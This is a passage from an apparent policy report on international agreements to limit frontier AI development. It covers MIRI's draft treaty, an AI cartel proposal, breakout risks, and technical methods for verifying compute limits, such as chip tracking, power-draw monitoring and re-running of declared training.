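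The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would add deterrence to prevent such abuses. An international organisation would hold most of the world's computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities. Its procedures would at first resemble those of the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the 1950s gave a common authority power over its members' coal and steel industries. The organisation could cut off anyone who did dangerous work. Member states could stop the organisation itself, at first through shared off-switches and in extreme cases by acting alone.

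The risks of an off-switch depend on how many countries must agree to use it. Suppose ten countries each have a 5% chance a year of wrongly deciding to use it, independently of one another. If any of them can act alone, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 40% a year. If three must agree, it is about 1%. However, requiring agreement also makes it easier for a guilty country's allies to protect it.

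The strategy gives France, Britain and the European Union a large role. They could form an early coalition and announce which AI projects they would act to stop, partly to convince people in reluctant countries that racing is self-defeating. This has the same weakness as MAIM, since a European threat to disable an American project would be hard to believe. The country that hosted the facilities could also seize them, which in a crisis might be quicker than building a secret project from nothing.

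### The "dead zone" for arms control

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is unusually ill-suited to arms control. Every arms agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it weakens the inspected country. The difficulty of doing both depends on two features of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When its use is widespread, close access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology that is hard to distinguish and widely integrated falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where an inspection thorough enough to be useful would reveal too much to be acceptable.

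| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | How widely integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Yes | Narrowly | Rivals can verify limits with little access |
| Warships and aircraft | Yes | Widely | Limits are possible because inspectors need not look closely |
| Nuclear technology | No | Narrowly | States accept close inspections |
| Biotechnology | No | Widely in the economy, less so in armed forces | States agreed to a ban without routine inspections |
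| AI | No | Widely in both | Dead zone |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But an inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

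Biotechnology is a closer match for AI. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, and the agents are microscopic. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 created no inspection system, and the Soviet Union then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because it feared exposing companies' secrets and its own work on biological defence.

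AI is more widely integrated into civilian and military activity than nuclear technology, and its military uses are at least as hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. The same model may plan deliveries for a shop and supplies for an army. An inspector who examined the model closely enough to tell the difference might learn how it works, what data went into it and where an enemy could exploit its mistakes. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", at least for the models themselves.

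MIRI's treaty avoids half of this problem because it would limit large civilian and military training runs alike, so inspectors would only need to tell large runs from small ones. Countries would, however, lose the civilian benefits of more capable general-purpose AI. Inspections could also still expose secrets, because developers would have to show inspectors their code and training data for medium-sized runs. The treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, but rivals would suspect those sites most.

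### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping AI-enabled weapons distinguishable from civilian products instead of limiting AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would agree on standards that only military systems had to meet. These systems might carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware and networks, or explain their decisions in a form people can check.

Government policy has previously made civilian and military technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while the space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This helped each government count the other's missiles, though neither had made the change for that purpose.

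Members would sell advanced military AI only to countries that followed the rules. Companies might join to keep their access to government customers. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because companies could have lost $600 million a year if they were shut out of regulated markets.

A missing watermark doesn't prove that a system is civilian, and Vaynman and Volpe admit that cartel members would have reasons to cheat. They think a cartel can work only if any secret lead is short, cheating brings little advantage, and the first country to reach AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. They also assume that breakthroughs will remain fairly public. The cartel might therefore help manage the gradual competition that Michael Mazarr expects, but it would offer little protection during an intelligence explosion inside a secretive laboratory.

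### The employees' letter and limits on automated research

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a much more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", explaining that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

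The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatures.

The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, a critic of MAIM, told Fortune (2026) that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The letter is still useful evidence about the race, because people who run competing companies have said publicly that they may need a way to slow down together, as one would expect in a coordination game. It is weaker evidence that they would slow down once they had a way to do so.

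The letter also does not specify when to slow down. A limit could apply once AI does a certain share of AI research, or speeds it up by a certain amount. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy already included a threshold for a model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a roughly 20-year ban on superintelligence, would also prohibit AI that substantially improves other AI.

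Thresholds of this kind target the danger more directly than a limit on computing, but, as with MAIM's red line, it can be unclear whether a developer has crossed them. For example, if governments agreed to act when progress reached twice its old speed, Anthropic and a rival could plausibly disagree about whether Anthropic was over the limit, because METR's estimates for the company fell on both sides of it. A threshold like this might work better as a trigger for closer inspection than as grounds for punishment.

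### How a limit could itself lead to conflict

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 ran into several problems that a limit on AI might face. The United States set off 37 nuclear devices in Nevada in the weeks before the moratorium began. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union prepared for new tests while talks were going on, then broke the moratorium in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months.

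Negotiations over AI could set off a similar rush. MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep using models trained before it takes effect, so each company would have reason to finish its largest training run before then. A government that expected the treaty to lock in its rival's lead would have even more reason to hurry. The two countries could reduce this danger by freezing the largest runs when talks began, if they could agree to a freeze that early.

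Once a limit was in force, suspicion of cheating could be as dangerous as cheating itself. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, although UN inspectors in the country had found no evidence of them. MIRI's proposed treaty would give a suspected state time to answer. The state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The treaty's Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.

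This procedure would work much better against a small country than between the United States and China. The council needs consensus to order a special inspection, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and inspectors, but if one concluded that the other was cheating, it would be left with much the same choices as under MAIM.

MIRI's treaty explicitly allows force as a last resort, against members and non-members. A state could sabotage or bomb a project if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence and lesser measures had failed or would take too long. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to seize territory. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a non-member such as Russia might not. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American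 strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but the three countries were at war eight months later.

Like MAIM's defenders, Scher and colleagues reply that states would use force anyway and that clear rules make miscalculation less likely. They also rely on incentives, since only members could own large numbers of AI chips. This is a good answer for most countries, because only a few companies supply advanced chips and members could probably stop a newcomer by refusing to sell to it. The argument is less convincing for China, which already makes some of its own chips and could leave the treaty with a large stock.

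### When a pause ends

Breakout is an attempt to build superintelligence after leaving or breaking an agreement, before others can stop it. MIRI's treaty makes this easier by letting countries keep their chips. A cluster of 16 H100s needs two years to reach the upper training limit, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at the same efficiency would pass it in under three hours. If chip production continued during a long pause, countries would resume development with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

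A member would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and hand over or disable its large clusters during that time. Nobody could easily make the United States or China comply. Scher and colleagues consider destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they think this would sacrifice too much useful AI. They prefer to let the council limit yearly chip production so that countries can replace old chips but not build up a reserve.

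Stronger safeguards have also been suggested. Each country could install a switch that lets the other permanently disable its chips, or they could place important data centres in third countries. These measures would make it harder for either country to break out of the limits, but could make a crisis worse. During a confrontation over Taiwan, a Chinese leader with a switch for American data centres would be tempted to use it first, and American leaders would have reason to disconnect it beforehand. Requiring several countries to renew a licence regularly would make a shutdown less sudden, although letting the licence lapse would also be a form of attack.

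Phased entry might avoid some of these dangers. Scher and colleagues imagine the two governments starting with a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then give notice of major training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year. They would limit training and collect chips only later, possibly starting with the largest data centres. Each side could test the other's honesty before giving up anything vital, but a side that wanted to cheat would have more time to hide chips.

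### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

All of these proposals ask the two governments for something that neither has yet offered:

| Proposal | Washington would have to... | Beijing would have to... |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | give up its lead and control private companies' chips and research | admit American inspectors and accept limits on its growing chip industry |
| Joint project, with or without deterrence | place its best chips and models under shared control | trust an organisation built largely on American technology |
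| AI cartel | mark its military AI and let rivals audit it | separate military from civilian AI and enforce the rules on its companies |
| Employees' pacing letter | pay for the tools and share them | help to design them, so that it can trust them later |

Taiwan complicates any agreement about chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for nuclear materials under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. China would have to tolerate this, and the United States would have to let China help oversee the factories that American AI companies depend on.

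Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Little in the diplomacy of 2026 suggests that this has changed, given President Trump's reluctance to add guardrails. The employees' request is the easiest to grant because Washington could begin the work without China's agreement and without slowing any company. Advance notice of large training runs would be a plausible next step for the dialogue that Trump and Xi have approved. It would reveal some of each country's plans without requiring either to stop anything.

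## Could limits on AI development be verified?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to slow its AI development on the other's word alone. Inspectors would have to establish where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and that nobody has a large hidden stock.

Much of the current work develops two earlier proposals. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested tracking chips from the factory and re-running parts of a developer's training to check its records. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues surveyed methods that included satellite images, financial intelligence and inspections at short notice. In 2025 Baker, Kulp and colleagues described how such methods could back one another up in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They point out that a cheat will look for the weakest point, so even perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if undeclared ones go unnoticed.

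| Method | What it can reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Where new chips go | Could start soon, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Satellites and power records | Undeclared data centres | Works for large sites if nobody hides them |
| Site inspection | How many chips a site has and whether they are on | Needs access but no new technology |
| Network taps | Which data enters and leaves | Designs only |
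| Power sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | Tests on single chips |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a developer's records are true | Partly developed, needs facilities both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | What a chip computes | Basic versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation | Ready, but of unknown reliability |

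### Why limit both clusters and training?

MIRI's draft treaty would limit training runs to 10^24 operations and unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its advertised speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The time it takes to reach the training limit is therefore

10^24 / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

With 16 chips, this is about five years. With 1,000 chips, it is about a month. (Scher and colleagues' estimate of two years for 16 chips implies about 10^15 operations a second, which is closer to what the chip can do with less precise 8-bit arithmetic.)

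Neither limit would work well alone. If governments limited only training, a developer with 1,000 unmonitored chips could break the limit in a month, probably before anyone noticed. If they limited only the size of unmonitored clusters, a developer could train a model of any size in a declared data centre. With both limits, inspectors watch every cluster that could break the training limit quickly, and they have years to find a smaller cluster before it could do so.

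Few cheaters would start a five-year training run, because a run started later with better chips and methods would finish first. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months at today's rate of progress, and about two years under a treaty that restricts research. In two years, 16 chips would complete only about 40% of the 10^24 operations.

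### Tracking chips from the factory

Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track its location and owner until it is destroyed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers this feasible because so few companies make advanced chips or the high-bandwidth memory they need. A secret factory is unlikely for now because advanced chip plants are too large and complex to hide. Inspectors would also need access to China's chip plants.

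Smugglers could still divert registered chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples to find out whether any are missing. If 1% of a country's registered chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip. But in a country with a million chips, 1% is 10,000, enough to reach 10^24 operations in three days. To detect a missing 0.1% with the same confidence, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips.

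Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but might leave about a million unaccounted for. The parties to an agreement would therefore start with considerable doubt about hidden stocks.

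### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government hid its chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

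Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The chips also run day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power after closing. Electricity companies have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its grid with customers' meter readings and cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

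A more careful cheat would hide the chips at businesses that already use a lot of power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips. To complete a run of 10^26 operations in two years, a cheat would need about 130 such sites. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one by visiting fewer than 3,000 random sites a year, a tenth of the number of inspections that the US workplace safety agency carries out annually.

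Smaller runs are much harder to find. A run of 10^25 operations needs only about 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. By the same method, a run of 10^24 operations, MIRI's limit, needs two sites, and inspectors would have to visit more than three-quarters of all possible hosts.

Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data. That assumption is reasonable when a government polices its own companies, but much less so when the government itself is cheating, because it could falsify readings or run the chips on a private generator.

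### What inspectors can see on site

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, install tamper-evident cameras and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. The IAEA already does similar work at nuclear sites. The host might delay the inspectors while it moves chips elsewhere, so most proposals include short-notice inspections.

Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort, because the operator can cut power to a whole site from a single point. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at a rack of running chips whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

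### Network taps and bandwidth limits

Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer customers' questions. Some proposals would limit the bandwidth between groups of chips so that they could serve customers but not train large models together. Such limits are becoming less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that developers can now spread large-scale training across sites using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

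Another option is to record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would compute short digital fingerprints, or hashes, of all the data passing through. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would test it without revealing it to the inspectors. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

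The gateway would also remove details such as message timing, which an operator could use to send hidden information. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it would not stop the work itself, and someone might carry the results out by hand. Taps between the chips would reveal more, though Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

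### Recognising work from its power use

Some of the most practical progress in 2026 came from measuring the electric current that flows into a chip. Training regularly updates the model's parameters, and each update causes a brief dip in the chip's power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

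They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When each disguise was new to the software, it caught three of them at least 99% of the time but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the detection rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

Someone cheating on a limit may disguise training in ways that nobody has anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore used recordings of permitted work alone to set an alarm for anything that looked different. The system caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in its main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many for inspectors to investigate each one.

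The system also depends on initial recordings that contain no training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that Kimpson used to set the alarm's threshold, the system missed the best-disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre, but only in simulation.

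Even a perfect method of detecting training would miss a company that used existing models to do AI research. Power sensors might not be able to distinguish that work from answering customers' questions.

Power use is also a poor guide to how much computing a chip has done, because the energy needed for each operation varies. If the other equipment's power use is steady, the amount of work that an operator could hide is at most

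declared work × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) / (lowest energy per hidden operation).

In a hypothetical example, declared work takes up half of a chip's capacity. Each declared operation might use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and each hidden one uses at least 1. The operator can use as little energy as possible for the declared work and put the energy saved into hidden work, which could then take up to 25% of the chip's capacity without being detected. If inspectors could narrow the range to between 1 and 1.1 units, hidden work could take up to only 5% of capacity.

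*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of these ranges on older Nvidia A100 chips. An operator could hide at least 41% of a chip's capacity from someone who saw only its power use. The worst-case limit was 116%, which is above 100% because hidden work can use faster, less precise arithmetic. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of capacity would still be enough to perform 10^24 operations in less than a week.

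### Re-running declared work

Re-running parts of the training also tests whether a developer's records are true. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, together with the data and code. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on a secure cluster, and check that they get the same result. So that both sides can trust the cluster, the inspectors could supply and operate its computers while the host controlled what left the building.

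Re-running a computation may not reproduce its results exactly, because different hardware and software can round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that accepts small differences and can check many blocks of work at once. A dishonest developer might still construct false records that pass, and Baker and colleagues say this problem is not fully solved. Re-running also cannot detect work that the developer never declared, so inspectors would have to combine it with power sensors or network taps.

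### Security features in the chips

The chips could also provide evidence of how they are used. Many have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues suggest using this feature to make a chip sign a certificate for every job, recording the model, data and code used. These certificates would reveal more than any external sensor.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), introduced in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would add enforcement. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that would monitor every instruction and data transfer and could block forbidden work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both new chips and devices that could be fitted to existing ones. *Toward a Global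 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends simpler measures in the meantime, such as offline licensing, in which a chip works fully only if it regularly receives a new licence.

Existing security hardware has a discouraging record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. A government would have far more resources, and it would physically possess the chips. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. China would also have to trust that American chip designers had not built in a way to spy on it.

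### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Large violations involve many people, any of whom might reveal them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. A secret network of small sites would also need electricians and repair technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could meet staff regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and offer rewards. The inspectors would ask only about possible violations, so that employees did not give away unrelated secrets.

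Suppose 100 people know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, it falls to 18%. A government can also choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host country's permission, and the IAEA has often learned about secret nuclear work from them. But other countries may find the agencies' evidence hard to check, and the host might treat the spying as hostile even if it has nothing to hide.

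### How fixed limits weaken over time

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on training compute even under a treaty that restricted AI research. Parshall assumes that efficiency would then improve by 50% a year instead of tripling, so a training run of 10^24 operations five years from now would achieve what takes 7.6 × 10^24 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and violations would become smaller and harder to find.

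Newer chips make small sites less conspicuous because they need less space and power for the same amount of computing. A limit expressed in H100-equivalents accounts only for their greater speed. One of Nvidia's eight-chip B200 servers can do slightly more computing than 16 H100s and uses about 18 kilowatts with cooling, compared with 26 for the H100s.

Distributed training weakens limits on cluster size. Developers usually train a model in one building because the chips constantly exchange updates. With newer methods, each site can train its own copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that developers could use this approach to exceed every existing or proposed training limit with hardware below every proposed monitoring limit. For example, 63 sites with 16 chips each could together reach 10^24 operations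 in about a month, plus the time lost to coordination. MIRI's treaty would count these sites as a single cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were working together.

According to the same study, inspectors could still catch distributed training by combining several methods. A registry would record each chip's memory as well as its speed, because every site must be able to hold a full copy of the model. Whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and intelligence would help find what the registry missed.

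A higher limit is easier to verify. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 operations, the limit proposed in *A Narrow Path*, would occupy about 20,000 H100s for two years and draw 32 megawatts at a single site, which satellites could readily detect. But that limit would allow runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's limit would. Governments may have to choose between a strict limit that they cannot fully verify and a looser one that permits more dangerous AI.

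### Checking compliance without revealing secrets

Giving inspectors more access also gives them more opportunity to steal secrets, which is why Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. Katzke and Futerman think limits on superintelligence may avoid this problem because a project to build it would be distinct from civilian AI and the wider economy. That separation is doubtful while the leading projects belong to companies that also sell AI to millions of customers.

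Hashes and secure clusters are a more practical option, because inspectors could check a developer's compliance without seeing its model or data. Baker and colleagues compare three ways to run the tests. Software with fixed rules can give a simple pass or fail but may miss tricks its programmers did not foresee. Human auditors can follow up clues, but they remember any confidential information they see. AI auditors could investigate and then have their memories erased, an option that has become more realistic as AI agents have improved, but both governments would still have to trust the AI auditor.

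A chip registry would also give each country a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both countries could keep some weapons safe on submarines at sea, whereas a data centre cannot be moved.

### Could governments build the system in time?

Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that violators could probably evade the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Precise monitoring might require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, so millions of devices would have to be manufactured and installed. They list grants of $4.1 million for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.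 Together, these come to at most $14.1 million, enough to buy fewer than 500 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

The experiments of 2026 are progress, but they are far from a working system. If AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, a first agreement would have to rely mainly on declarations, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These methods are better suited to verifying a halt than a limit, because inspectors can already confirm that a known data centre is switched off but cannot yet prove that 100,000 running chips are doing only permitted work. However, a halt is also one of the hardest agreements for governments to accept.

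### How likely must detection be?

A government deciding whether to cheat faces the same kind of calculation as one deciding whether to risk sabotage under MAIM. In Parshall's version, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least gain / (gain + penalty). That chance must be at least 95% if the gain is 19 times the penalty, and at least 99% if it is 99 times the penalty. More inspections can help reach these levels. Parshall estimates that raising the chance of finding a hidden network from 95% to 99% takes only about 40% more visits.

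Detection must also come before the cheating succeeds, because a country with a decisive advantage could ignore any penalty. If steady random inspections have a 95% chance of exposing a secret project within two years, they have only about a 53% chance of exposing a project that needs six months before it is finished. A 53% chance of being caught would deter a government only if the penalty were nearly as large as the gain from succeeding.

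Several verification methods are more likely to detect a violation than one alone if they fail independently. For example, three methods that each have a 60% chance of detecting a violation would have about a 94% chance together. But a single government could undermine all three by falsifying electricity records, threatening whistleblowers and delaying inspectors. If the methods always failed together, the chance of detection would be only 60%.

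Sensitive methods also produce more false alarms, and a mistaken accusation could start a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation or a temporary pause at the suspect site. These steps would have to be quick, because a three-month inquiry would use up half the time other countries had to stop a six-month project.
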